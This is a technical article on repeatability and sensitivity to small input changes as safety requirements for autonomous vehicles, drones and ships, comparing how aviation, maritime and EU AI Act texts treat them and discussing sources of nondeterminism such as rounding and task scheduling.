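# Repeatability and sensitivity to small input changes as safety requirements for autonomous systems, and the go/no-go exception

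## What repeatability and low sensitivity mean for a machine that decides

Some regulators require machines that make decisions on their own to be repeatable and to have low sensitivity. A machine is repeatable if the same data always lead it to the same decision. Its sensitivity is low if a small change in the data never produces a sharply different decision. The rules are most developed for aircraft, ships and road vehicles, where a machine may have only seconds to brake, turn or abandon a manoeuvre. A decision with only two outcomes, such as stopping or continuing, cannot have low sensitivity everywhere, because at some point a tiny change in the data must switch the machine from one outcome to the other. A rule that requires low sensitivity therefore needs an exception for these go/no-go decisions.

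### From sensor data to action

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*, call a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision. They grant that even a thermostat makes decisions. Smith (2022), in *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability*, describes autonomy as a transfer of decision-making from people to a system, and divides the system's work into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. One of Smith's examples is the infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's blood. Older pumps keep the dose within preset limits, but newer ones are starting to assess whether a requested dose is dangerous, which used to be a clinician's job.

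The decision function of an autonomous system turns sensor data and stored state into a choice of action. It can be written as a = f(x, s), where x is the inputs, s is the internal state (whatever the system remembers from earlier moments) and a is the action. The system also updates s after each decision, so what its sensors pick up now can affect what it does a second later. Engineers have some freedom to choose where f begins. In a car, x could be the raw camera pixels or the list of vehicles and pedestrians that other software has extracted from them. The choice matters because the same small change in the scene can affect the pixels and the list very differently.

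Some actions vary continuously. A vehicle can brake with any force from zero to its maximum, so it can brake slightly more or slightly less. Other actions are discrete. When an automated vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and the signal ahead turns amber, it must either stop or continue, because a compromise would leave it in the middle of the junction on red. Its inputs include its speed and its distance from the stop line, and its internal state includes when the light changed and whether it has already begun to brake. Once it has decided to stop, it can again vary its braking force continuously.

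### Two properties, four combinations

Repeatability means that f returns the same action whenever x and s are the same. Sensitivity is the amount by which the action changes when an input changes by a small, stated amount. The usual way to write a limit on it appears in the glossary of a concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02) by EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, under the name "stability of the model":

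‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

The formula means that if two inputs differ by less than δ, their outputs must differ by less than ε. It has no practical use until someone chooses values for δ and ε. A controller may be stable when δ is a centimetre but fail badly when δ is a metre.

If a system has a random element, its runs differ even when the input is the same, so a fair test of sensitivity compares average outputs or, for discrete actions, the probabilities of each action. A system can have both repeatability and low sensitivity, either one alone, or neither.

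| System | Same input again | Input slightly changed |
|---|---|---|
| A brake controller that applies 0.1 m/s² of braking for every metre by which the gap ahead falls short of 40 m | **Repeatable:** 1.00 m/s² at a gap of 30 m, every time | **Insensitive:** 1.01 m/s² at 29.9 m |
| A hash function, which scrambles a file into a short fingerprint | **Repeatable:** the same fingerprint every time | **Sensitive:** one altered bit changes about half the bits of the fingerprint |
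| The same brake controller with a random amount added, up to 0.2 m/s² either way | **Not repeatable:** anything from 0.80 to 1.20 m/s² | **Insensitive:** the average moves from 1.00 to 1.01 m/s² |
| A rule that brakes with probability 0.9 if the gap is under 30 m, and 0.1 otherwise | **Not repeatable:** it brakes on some runs only | **Sensitive:** the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 between 30.1 m and 29.9 m |

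Some natural systems, like the hash function, are deterministic but highly sensitive to small changes. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023), a textbook, quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré on systems in which small initial differences may generate very large differences later, and names the weather as one. The book then calls such behaviour non-deterministic, which confuses sensitivity with non-determinism. The equations still fix a single outcome for each exact starting point. Sensitivity instead reduces predictability, which EASA's glossary defines separately as the degree to which anyone can correctly forecast a system's state.

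Repeatability and low sensitivity are no longer independent when a decision has only two outcomes, because they conflict at the point where the decision switches. If "continue" is 0 and "stop" is 1, two decisions differ by either 0 or 1, so any ε of 1 or less means that the decision cannot change between inputs within δ of each other. If the vehicle stops from far away and continues from close up, a repeatable function must jump from one value to the other at some distance in between, which violates this limit. A random rule could avoid the jump by letting the probability of stopping rise gradually from 0 to 1 as the distance grows, but near the switch it would give different answers to the same input.

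### Neighbouring terms

Determinism is the concept closest to repeatability and the hardest to define. Edwards notes in *On Determinism*, a survey of its forms in models of computation, that the term means different things to different people. Here, a decision function is deterministic if its inputs and internal state fully determine its output and it has no random element. Every deterministic function is repeatable, but a repeatable function need not be deterministic. For example, a vehicle may plan by drawing a thousand random candidate paths. If every path it draws ends at the stop line, the decision is "stop" on every run, even though the planner uses randomness.

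Determinism and repeatability also differ in what they apply to. Lee (2015), in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, argues that determinism is a property of models, which the physical machine matches only more or less closely. A chip with a deterministic design can still go wrong if it overheats or if a stray particle flips a bit in its memory. An engineer can look for repeatability in the machine itself by running it again.

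The international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, defines repeatability as agreement between measurements made over a short time when the procedure, operators, instrument and place stay the same (JCGM, 2012). Reproducibility is agreement between measurements made in different places, by different operators and with different instruments. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a paper on auditing the training of a machine-learning model, makes a similar distinction for computing, where a reproducible result is the same bit for bit on different hardware, such as an ordinary processor and a graphics chip. A program that always gives the same result on one chip is repeatable, but it is not reproducible if it gives a different result on another.

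The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. In standard double precision, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, so subtracting 10¹⁶ then gives 0. Subtracting 10¹⁶ first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics chips split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and different designs combine the pieces in different orders. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical outputs from language models, even on separate physical cards of the same type, once the experimenters had fixed the chip model, the software versions, the number format and the division of work between chips. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) cites NVIDIA's own documentation that no routine in the company's neural-network library guarantees identical results across chip designs.

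Nobody would notice discrepancies this small in a continuous output such as braking force, but they can change which option a program picks when the top two scores nearly tie. In language models, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), low-precision rounding leaves many such choices close enough to flip. A change of hardware therefore acts as another small perturbation, and whether it has a visible effect depends on how sensitive the decision function is.

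Reliability and robustness concern how well the machine does its job. EASA's glossary defines reliability as the probability that an item performs its required function without failing, under specified conditions and for a specified time. Fisher and colleagues consider a system reliable if it makes good decisions in all situations, which may occasionally mean breaking a rule, such as driving briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash. EASA's glossary defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance under all foreseeable conditions.

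Repeatability and low sensitivity do not always accompany the properties in the table. Given the same data, a vehicle might pass a fallen branch on the left in one run and on the right in the next. It is not repeatable, but it may still be reliable if both routes are safe. If moving the branch by a centimetre changes the route, the vehicle is sensitive but may still be robust. A vehicle that continues through every amber signal, whatever its distance from the signal, is dangerous even though it has no sensitivity at all.

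Correctness is also a separate property, because neither definition requires a correct answer. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) describes rounding error as "incorrectness that is in fact repeatable". With the same program, hardware and order of operations, the result is equally wrong each time.

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a driverless Waymo car hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, so that it straddled two lanes. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports that the software mispredicted where the pickup would go because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in persistently different directions. Nobody was hurt, and the company updated its whole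 fleet between 20 December and 12 January. The two cars cannot have received identical data, so the software made the same mistake across a range of similar inputs. Low sensitivity has this effect when the software's answer is wrong.

### What counts as the same input

The phrase "the same data" is clear only for a system without memory. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C. At 20 °C the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too warm. Designers separate the two switching points, a technique called hysteresis, so that noise in the reading does not repeatedly switch the heating on and off. The thermostat is not random, but it would seem so to an observer who saw only the temperature. A vehicle stores much more information about the past. Given the same camera frame of a cyclist at the kerb, software that has tracked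 the cyclist for three seconds can predict a swerve, while software that started a moment ago has no estimate of the cyclist's speed to use.

Some definitions of determinism leave out internal state. EASA's glossary counts a system as deterministic if identical inputs produce identical outputs. That wording may change, since EASA (2026) took comments on a proposed Issue 03 until August. In lecture slides from 2016, Lee requires exactly one behaviour given both the initial state and the inputs. The thermostat is deterministic under Lee's definition but not under a literal reading of EASA's.

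Counting the state as an input does not always make a program deterministic. In the 2015 paper, Lee considers a program that receives data while it is running and whose behavior can depend on when the data arrives. If the arrival time is not among "the inputs", even a simple program that executes one instruction after another may be nondeterministic. On servers that run language models, other people's requests can be a hidden input. These servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group affects the order of the additions, so, as *DiFR* (2025) explains, the same request can yield slightly different numbers depending on how busy the server is.

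*Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2010) models a system as a set of states, a set of inputs and a relation that lists which states may follow each state under each input. The system is nondeterministic if the same state and input can lead to more than one next state. If the description leaves out something that affects the outcome, such as the clock or the server's load, its effect will therefore look like chance. Lee (2021) makes the general point in *Determinism* that whether a model is deterministic depends on how one defines its inputs and behaviour.

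A repeatability requirement must list what has to be the same for two situations to count as the same. If the list is too short, a sound machine fails because its memory differs between the two. If the list includes every stored bit and the time to the microsecond, no situation ever occurs twice, so any machine passes.

On the road, inputs hardly ever repeat exactly, even with a short list, because sensors are noisy. JCGM defines random measurement error as the part of the error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement. Suppose a camera with a million pixels points at a motionless scene, and each pixel independently has a 90 per cent chance of giving exactly the same value in the next frame. The chance that the whole frame repeats is 0.9 to the millionth power, or about one in 10⁴⁵⁷⁵⁷. Simulations can also vary between runs. When Chance and colleagues ran identical scenarios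 repeatedly in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, road users' positions deviated by up to 59 cm from their average path; the researchers considered 1 cm acceptable.

To show that a decision function is repeatable, an engineer has to restore the same internal state and replay recorded data into it. On the road, the vehicle at 15 m/s may meet the same amber signal on two mornings, but be a few centimetres nearer the line and slightly slower on the second. Repeatability does not guarantee the same choice both times, because the inputs differ. A decision function built like a hash would be fully repeatable, yet it could still stop the vehicle on the first morning and continue on the second. The drivers behind can count on similar behaviour in similar situations only if the function also has low sensitivity to small input changes.

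## What the rules and guidance say

None of the provisions described below combines a demand for repeatability, a limit on sensitivity and an exception for go/no-go decisions. British guidance on drones contains the demand for repeatability, and European guidance on machine learning in aviation contains a limit on the effect of small input changes. Most texts on ships require "predictable" behaviour, which is a different property. The exception for go/no-go decisions appears in none of them. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the combined rule to any one regulator, and anyone who relies on it is combining texts that differ in wording and legal force.

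### The same response to the same data

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2024), a guidance document also called CAP 722, states the requirement for repeatability most plainly. Section 4.5 covers "high authority" systems, such as flight control and engine control systems, that evaluate data, choose a course of action and carry it out without waiting for a person. Such a system "must always respond in the same way to the same set of data". The guidance classes systems that need a human operator to confirm their proposals separately, as "highly automated".

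CAP 722 calls the required property determinism and explains it in two ways that are not quite consistent. The words just quoted describe repeatability, but the introduction to the same section treats a response as deterministic if it results from a pre-designed process for evaluating data and activating an output. A drone might choose at random between climbing and descending when another aircraft approaches. If its engineers designed the whole program in advance, the drone arguably fits the introduction's description, but it plainly fails the requirement for the same response. A planner that draws random numbers but still reaches the same decision every time would meet both descriptions.

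The guidance only partly defines what counts as the same data. The Civil Aviation Authority describes the dataset as a picture of the current situation, including the status of relevant systems and data on geography and the environment. A drone's battery charge and any open faults therefore count, but whether the drone's memory counts is less clear. Two collision-avoidance systems may command turns in different directions on the same radar return if only one of them has been tracking the approaching aircraft. If "status" includes the stored track, the two systems have different data and both comply; otherwise, the design does not comply. The guidance also leaves open how alike two responses must be to count as the same, and section 4.5 prescribes no test.

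The Authority derives its demand from the certification specifications for aircraft equipment, in paragraphs numbered 1309 or 2510 depending on the type of aircraft. For large aeroplanes, paragraph 1309 limits the probability of a failure, with stricter limits for worse consequences. A system with a random element could in principle stay within such a limit. Determinism is therefore the Authority's interpretation of what the specifications require "at this point in time", and the guidance leaves room for it to change. According to the same section, no regulation specifically prohibits non-deterministic systems, but aviation could not accept one until its developers had dealt with a number of safety assessment issues, which the section does not list.

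CAP 722 describes learning systems as systems that use data about their earlier actions to bring their results closer to a desired outcome. A drone that has learned from one flight may respond differently to the same data on the next, so it meets the demand for repeatability only if the learned values count as part of the data. The Civil Aviation Authority does not rule out learning systems, but it expects that the general safety requirements may keep operators from using them to their full potential. It also expects that these systems may be more prone to emergent behaviour, which nobody designed into them. They would need very detailed evaluation.

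The guidance uses a dictionary definition of autonomy, freedom from external control or influence, and concludes that no current drone system is autonomous because its own rule requires all of them to be deterministic. Yet later paragraphs set out duties for "autonomous" drones. Fisher and colleagues define autonomy only by the absence of human supervision, so a fully repeatable drone can be autonomous under their definition, which avoids the contradiction.

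The demand for the same response is at least a decade old. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2015), the sixth edition of CAP 722, contains it in almost identical words. That edition also noted that all civil aviation standards assumed that a competent human could take direct control within a few seconds, and it expected authorities to insist on this for the foreseeable future. Both editions keep every drone under the command of a remote pilot, but the 2024 edition keeps the demand without the assumption that the pilot can always step in quickly. Its section 4.5 replaces the earlier passage with a scale of six levels of automation, and at the highest level no human intervention is possible. The catalogue page of the Civil Aviation Authority (2024) lists the edition of 16 April 2024 as the current one.

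The Australian Naval Classification Authority (2024) uses the word "repeatable" in a different sense in its rules for the control systems of uncrewed naval vessels. Rule 15 requires the manufacturer to have processes for patching, modifying and rolling back the software while the vessel continues to deliver its capability in a safe, reliable and repeatable way. "Repeatable" here describes the vessel's ability to do its job before and after an update. Individual decisions may change, and sometimes they should. For example, Waymo updated its software after its vehicles had hit the same towed pickup twice, so that they would respond differently to similar data.

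Other texts call for consistency, which is related to repeatability. Paragraph 10.6 of the International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships, which its Maritime Safety Committee adopted in 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), calls for consistent, stable and resilient software. Chapters 9, 10 and 16 of the code contain no clause on repeatability. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". A system that is right 99 per cent of the time this year and next performs consistently in that sense, even if it fails at different points each time someone replays the same data.

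### Predictable decisions

Rules and guidance for ships mostly call for predictability. Rule 10 of the Australian Naval Classification Authority requires "safe, predictable and reliable decision-making", so that the vessel can operate as described in its Operating and Support Intent. The chapter does not define "predictable". If it means that people can forecast what the system will do, as in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's glossary, it differs from both repeatability and low sensitivity to small input changes. An officer on watch could forecast the choices of a controller with a small random element fairly well, but not those of a repeatable decision function built like a hash.

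Two other Australian rules give some idea of what the drafters wanted. Rule 12 requires the system to show commanders clearly which activities it may carry out once they start it, and Rule 11 requires it to display, record and explain its decisions in plain English. Both concern what people know about the machine, so a designer could satisfy them with a good display and an accurate log, without changing the decision function. Rule 13 requires means to verify and validate the system's performance throughout its design life, but it does not specify a method or a pass mark.

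Lloyd's Register is a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and certifies that they comply. Its *LR Code for Unmanned Marine Systems* (2017) requires a control system to operate "in a predictable manner" and to respond in a timely, accurate and predictable way, within the limits of its equipment and the vessel's ability to manoeuvre. The code uses the same phrase for electrical systems, navigation systems and the hull, which must respond predictably to loads. This repetition suggests that the drafters applied a general engineering expression to each system in turn. The phrase has a clear meaning for a hull, because an engineer can calculate how far a beam will bend under a known weight. The code does not give an equivalent calculation for a choice between turning and holding course.

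Maritime UK, an industry body, repeated the phrase almost unchanged in Version 2 (2018) of its code of practice for autonomous ships. The code also sets a more demanding standard for decisions. If a ship, without a human operator, makes a decision that affects safety, someone must have adequately demonstrated that the decision is commensurate with what a competent seafarer would correctly do in the same circumstances. This standard concerns the quality of decisions and can tolerate variation, since two competent officers may choose different safe courses past the same fishing boat. A ship that sometimes chose one course and sometimes the other could meet this standard and still fail the British test for drones.

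Regulation of road vehicles is moving towards a similar comparison with people. The draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems uses the safety of a competent and careful human driver as its benchmark. The assessment covers the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough), tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring after sale. Under such a scheme, assessors judge the vehicle by how safely it drives, and they can catch a dangerous inconsistency without a separate rule on repeatability. Whether they would catch a rare one depends on how much driving they see.

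### Small changes in the data

CAP 722 does not limit how sharply a decision may change when the data change slightly. A drone that always turns left when another aircraft is 500.0 m away and always turns right when it is 499.9 m away gives the same response to the same data. The Civil Aviation Authority also wants the action for any given dataset to be appropriate and to endanger neither the aircraft nor other people nearby. The design therefore complies if both turns are safe and fails if either is dangerous, however sharply the drone switches between them.

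The guidance deals with small errors before they reach the decision. Developers must ensure that the data behind autonomous control have enough integrity to maintain basic safety, which requires robust communications and a system for validating data. They must also show that the drone is protected from "spoofing", in which someone feeds it false or misleading data. These duties make erroneous changes in the input rarer, but they don't affect how the drone responds to a genuine change of 10 cm.

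The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has come closer to limiting sensitivity itself. Its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024) uses its formula for stability to set objectives for anyone who seeks approval. The applicant should verify that a trained model is stable throughout its operational design domain (the stated conditions in which the system is designed to work) and robust in adverse conditions. The applicant should then repeat both checks on the "inference model", the version converted to run on the aircraft's hardware. Repeating them is sensible because chips differ in how they round numbers. Under another objective, the applicant should check whether the learning algorithm would have produced a very different model from slightly different training data.

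The applicant still has to find values for δ and ε, the formula's limits on input and output changes. Sensor noise is a natural starting point for δ, but ε depends on how the output is used. A one-metre error in estimated height hardly matters in cruise but matters a great deal just above the runway. A single pair of values for the whole operational design domain would be too loose for landing or needlessly strict everywhere else.

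The objectives also cover only the machine-learning part of the decision function. In an aircraft, the model may only find the runway in a camera image, and conventional software can then use that output to decide whether to continue the landing. The model could meet its stability objective while the complete system remained highly sensitive to small input changes, because the sensitivity would come from the conventional software.

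Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment. It also calls for measures against inputs designed to make a model err, which researchers call adversarial examples. These alterations are often too slight for a person to notice. The Act therefore addresses small deliberate changes specifically, while ordinary sensor noise falls under the general duty of resilience. It sets no numerical requirement for either type of change.

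Lloyd's Register also leaves the figure to the applicant. Its code requires the control system's resilience to be defined and justified for problems including hardware faults, operators' programming errors and incorrect sensor inputs. An applicant could state a δ and ε, though the clause does not require it. The same chapter requires an autonomous control system to react to changes in its environment, including other vessels and moving objects. Any limit on sensitivity makes this harder, because a ship must ignore a flicker on its radar but respond to a small boat, and the two can look much alike at long range.

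Programmers usually call software "stable" if it runs without crashing or freezing. The word also appears in the International Maritime Organization's code, but it should not be read there as a limit on sensitivity, because chapters 9, 10 and 16 have no clause on small input changes. A ship's software could run for a year without a fault and still reverse its decision because an input differed by a few centimetres.

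### Thresholds and stopping

None of these provisions exempts a go/no-go decision from a limit on sensitivity. Most of them set no such limit, but the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's formula does. A model whose only outputs are "land" and "go around" (abandon the landing and climb away) must break the formula where its output switches from one to the other. An applicant can avoid this by having the model estimate a continuous quantity, such as the distance to the runway, and leaving the choice to conventional software. The abrupt switch then happens in that software, to which the stability objective does not apply.

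The most specific provisions on switching between two outcomes concern emergency stops at sea. The Maritime UK code requires an automatic supervisor to recognise every known unsafe condition "with no false negatives". If the supervisor cannot tell whether conditions are safe, it must also stop the vessel, which means reducing propulsion to a level unlikely to cause damage. Under the code, designers should therefore prefer an unnecessary stop to a missed danger.

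Suppose that a vessel is safe as long as it stays at least 100 m from an obstacle, and that its distance sensor can be wrong by up to 5 m. A reading of 104 m could mean a true distance of 99 m, so safety is indeterminate and the vessel must stop. At a reading of 106 m, the true distance is at least 101 m, and the vessel may continue. The rule moves the threshold from 100 m to 105 m, but the decision is just as abrupt, because a change in the reading from 105.1 m to 104.9 m still switches the vessel from continuing to stopping. If a regulator added to this code a strict limit on sensitivity, the two requirements would conflict at 105 m.

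The code allows a more gradual response when a vessel loses its data links, so a brief dropout need not cause an immediate stop. If the vessel can still sense its surroundings properly, it first takes up a safe course and speed while the control station tries to restore contact. It makes an emergency stop if the link has not returned after "an appropriate grace time", or earlier if its own sensing indicates that it should. The code does not specify how long the grace time is. Because the decision depends on internal state, in this case how long the link has been down, two vessels with identical sensor readings can properly act differently. Another paragraph of the code has the vessel make an emergency stop when all critical links fail and mentions no grace time, so a designer would have to decide how to reconcile the two.

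How quickly the vessel must stop also depends on where it is. The propulsion may have to cut out within seconds during docking, but the code allows longer in the open ocean. Lloyd's Register similarly requires the vessel to fail to a safe state if it deviates from normal operation. It also requires that a person or system be able to override the autonomous controls within a time that suits the vessel's task. Neither text covers a manoeuvre that has become too dangerous to abandon. Both depend on a safe state being available, which is much less likely for a large ship halfway through a narrow channel than for a survey boat in calm water.

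### How binding the texts are

CAP 722 is guidance and, according to its foreword, "not, in itself, regulation". The Civil Aviation Authority says that every requirement in it comes from either a regulation or an official acceptable means of complying with one, and that "must" indicates a mandatory requirement. A drone developer making the case for a non-repeatable system would therefore be arguing about the underlying certification specifications, and CAP 722 indicates what answer to expect.

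The Australian naval rules are stricter in form but less detailed. According to the Australian Department of Defence's web page *Division 5*, Part 1 contains mandatory requirements for the design of a naval vessel. Part 2 is to supply technical standards for meeting them, and Part 3 is to explain how to apply those standards and verify the result. Parts 2 and 3 were still in development when the department last updated the page, in June 2024, so designers were required to achieve predictable decisions before they had official standards or guidance for doing so. Any numerical limit on sensitivity would belong in Part 2. In Britain, according to the Defence Maritime Regulator's *DSA03 DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems*, the application of its regulations depends on a vessel's classification, which the Registrar of MOD Shipping decides.

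When a classification society calls a rule "mandatory", an owner must comply with it to get a certificate. Under the Lloyd's Register code, published as a preliminary release, the applicant proposes technical solutions in a verification plan and the society decides whether to accept them. The amount of checking that follows depends on the consequences of a system failure, which the code grades as high, medium or low. The American society ABS went further in July 2022 by changing its document from a "guide" to "requirements". ABS's *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) explains that guides contain requirements only for optional labels on a ship's certificate, whereas documents in the "requirements" series are mandatory for classification.

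The British industry code has remained voluntary. The cover of Version 8, the Society of Maritime Industries' *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* (2024), reads "A Voluntary Code". The Society's announcement of Version 9, *Maritime Autonomous Systems Regulatory Working Group (MASRWG)*, confirms that the guide is not a legal document, but reports that several manufacturers have clients who require compliance in contract negotiations. The code can therefore become binding on those manufacturers once they sign a contract.

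The International Maritime Organization's (IMO) code is also non-mandatory for now. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Global cooperation brings breakthrough on first international Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Code* describes it as the first of its kind, after eight years of work in which the agency represented Britain. Under the IMO's road map, a mandatory version would be in force from 2032, so governments have several years to replace words such as "consistent" and "stable" with requirements that a surveyor could check.

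In European aviation, the EASA concept paper that sets out the stability objectives is guidance, and the proposed Issue 03 may revise it. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, a step towards putting such objectives into its formal rule system.

The AI Act is binding law, but its Article 15 does not apply directly to most of the machines discussed here. For motor vehicles, marine equipment and unmanned aircraft, the European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes further rules under each sector's laws. For other high-risk AI, the Act as adopted in 2024 set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for AI in other regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

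The United Nations working party on automated vehicles approved a draft regulation on automated driving in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote at its June session. UN vehicle regulations bind the countries that choose to apply them.

| Text and status | Repeatability | Sensitivity | Threshold exception | Test prescribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
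| Civil Aviation Authority, CAP 722 (April 2024): guidance | Same response to the same data | No limit; input data must have sufficient integrity | None | None |
| Australian Naval Classification Authority (May 2024): mandatory for naval vessels | "Predictable" decisions; "repeatable" only for capability across updates | No limit | None | Means of verification required, method left open |
| Lloyd's Register (February 2017): condition of a certificate | "Predictable" control | Resilience to incorrect sensor inputs, at a level to be defined and justified | None; safe state after abnormal behaviour | Set out in the applicant's verification plan |
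| Maritime UK, Version 2 (2018): voluntary | "Predictable" control; decisions to a competent seafarer's standard | No limit | None; emergency stop if safety is indeterminate | Risk assessment; no test of either property |
| International Maritime Organization code (2026): non-mandatory | "Consistent" software | "Stable" software; no clause on small changes | None | None for either property |
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency, Issue 02 (March 2024): guidance | Defines "deterministic" in its glossary | Stability, with δ and ε left to the applicant | None in the formula | Applicant verifies stability and robustness |
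| EU AI Act, Article 15 (2024): law, but only indirect for vehicles | Consistent performance over the lifecycle | Resilience to errors; measures against adversarial inputs | None | None |
| Draft UN regulation on automated driving (2026): binding where countries apply it | Overall safety standard instead | Overall safety standard instead | None | Audit, track tests and road tests of overall safety |

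## The case for requiring the same response to the same data

Certifiers judge a machine by tests done before it enters service. A passed test is evidence about later behaviour only if the machine behaves the same way again. *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* (Menard, Goens and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of a brake assistant that did not. The program looks for vehicles in the lane ahead and decides whether to make an emergency stop. It was published as a demonstration, not for use on the road, by AUTOSAR, a consortium that writes software standards for the car industry. The researchers ran it 20 times on the same hardware, with 100,000 video frames each time, and counted how often its components lost data or combined data that did not belong together. The error rate ranged from 0.018 per cent to 22.25 per cent, and seemed to depend mainly on exactly when each component had started.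 A certifier who saw only the best run could have approved a brake assistant that could go wrong on more than a fifth of its frames the next time someone started the car.

### Repairs, investigations and expectations

Engineers can repair a fault more easily if they can make it happen again. Suppose a vehicle fails to brake in one of every 200 replays of the same recording. An engineer changes the code, replays the recording 100 times and sees no failure. This proves little, because there was a 61 per cent chance of 100 clean replays even if the change did nothing. A repeatable vehicle fails on every replay until the fault is gone, so a single clean replay shows that the change worked, at least for that recording. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *LLM-42* that determinism in language models helps developers isolate bugs that appear only under particular conditions.

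After an accident, investigators need to know which part of the system failed. The fault may lie in how a machine perceives objects, reasons about them or selects an action, according to *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses for the US Department of Defense. One of the paper's examples is the crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian crossing the road at night. If a vehicle is repeatable and has logged its inputs and internal state, investigators can replay the last few seconds before a crash and change one thing at a time, such as entering the pedestrian's true position by hand. If the vehicle then brakes, the fault was in perception. If its response varies even between identical replays, they cannot tell whether their change or chance made the difference.

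A repeatable machine should also be easier for crews and other traffic to predict. A remote pilot who has seen a drone climb away from approaching aircraft fifty times will expect it to climb again. This is the weakest part of the case, because a repeatable machine can still choose differently when the situation is similar but not identical.

### What breaks repeatability, and what the remedies cost

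Software for cars and robots usually runs many tasks at once, and the order in which they finish can vary. In a small example by Menard and colleagues, a program sends a server requests to set a number, add to it and report the result. The result should be 3, but the server can handle the requests in any order, and the program printed four different answers. For instance, if the number starts at 0 and the requests are "set to 1", "add 2" and "report", the server can report 0, 1, 2 or 3.

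Handling messages in the wrong order can make a self-driving car dangerous. Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, cite earlier work on the driving software Autoware.Auto, in which a car told to stop and then reverse could act on the reverse command before it had stopped. They then ran a benchmark that imitates Autoware's software on ROS 2, a widely used framework for robots. Its planning component receives six streams of data, which form 15 pairs. For 12 of these pairs, the percentage of times one stream came before the other changed by more than ten points between runs. For three pairs, the usual order reversed completely.

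The remedy is a fixed schedule. Each message carries a timestamp from a logical clock, and each component processes messages in timestamp order, with a fixed rule for ties, regardless of how long the tasks take. With this schedule, the order was the same in all 20 runs, but the average delay was longer. The benchmark's laser scanner and planner each run every 100 ms, and the fixed schedule made every scan wait for almost a full cycle. Once the system had settled, a scan took 101 ms on average to produce a control signal, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 1.5 m. Under ordinary ROS 2, the average ranged from 3 to 87 ms, depending on when the two components started. However, the longest delay was about 102 ms with either method, so a designer who has to allow for the worst case loses very little.

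A fixed schedule can still run tasks in parallel. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (2026) describes a simulator that fixes when each task reads and writes data but runs independent tasks at the same time. The simulator reached 91 per cent of the greatest possible speed-up on 256 processor cores. Industry standards do not necessarily provide such a schedule, though. AUTOSAR's standard once included a "deterministic client", which controlled the order of tasks within a component but not the messages between components. According to *An Investigation of the AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform from an Industry Perspective* (2026), later releases removed this client.

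Rounding can make a program respond differently to the same data if the order of addition varies. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural networks. The next number after 1 that this format can store is about 1.0078, and values in between round to the nearer of the two. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap, so adding 1 then gives 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half the gap and is rounded away. A program that brakes whenever the total exceeds 1 would brake after the first order of addition but not the second. Ordered arithmetic prevents this by always adding the numbers in the same order, even if another order would be faster.

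Many route planners draw random points on a map, discard those inside obstacles and link the rest into a path, because checking every possible path would take too long. The random numbers come from a generator whose output is determined by a starting value, or seed, so an engineer can make the draws repeat by fixing the seed. This fails if two tasks share a generator, since whichever runs first gets the first number. It also fails if the planner searches until a time limit, because it examines more points when the processor is less busy. The planner therefore needs its own generator and a fixed number of points, so it sometimes stops with time to spare. If its fixed draws miss a narrow gap between two parked cars, it will miss the gap on every replay. A seed also controls only the random draws, and numerical differences need separate remedies, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains for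 language models.

Learning during operation also breaks repeatability, because it changes the decision function. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites research by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of a neural network's starting values led training to a vastly different model. Two drones that start with identical software and then learn separately could likewise end up responding differently to the same data, even after very similar flights. The remedy is to freeze the model before certification and release improvements as new versions. Each version needs fresh tests, and the vehicle cannot learn from its mistakes between versions.

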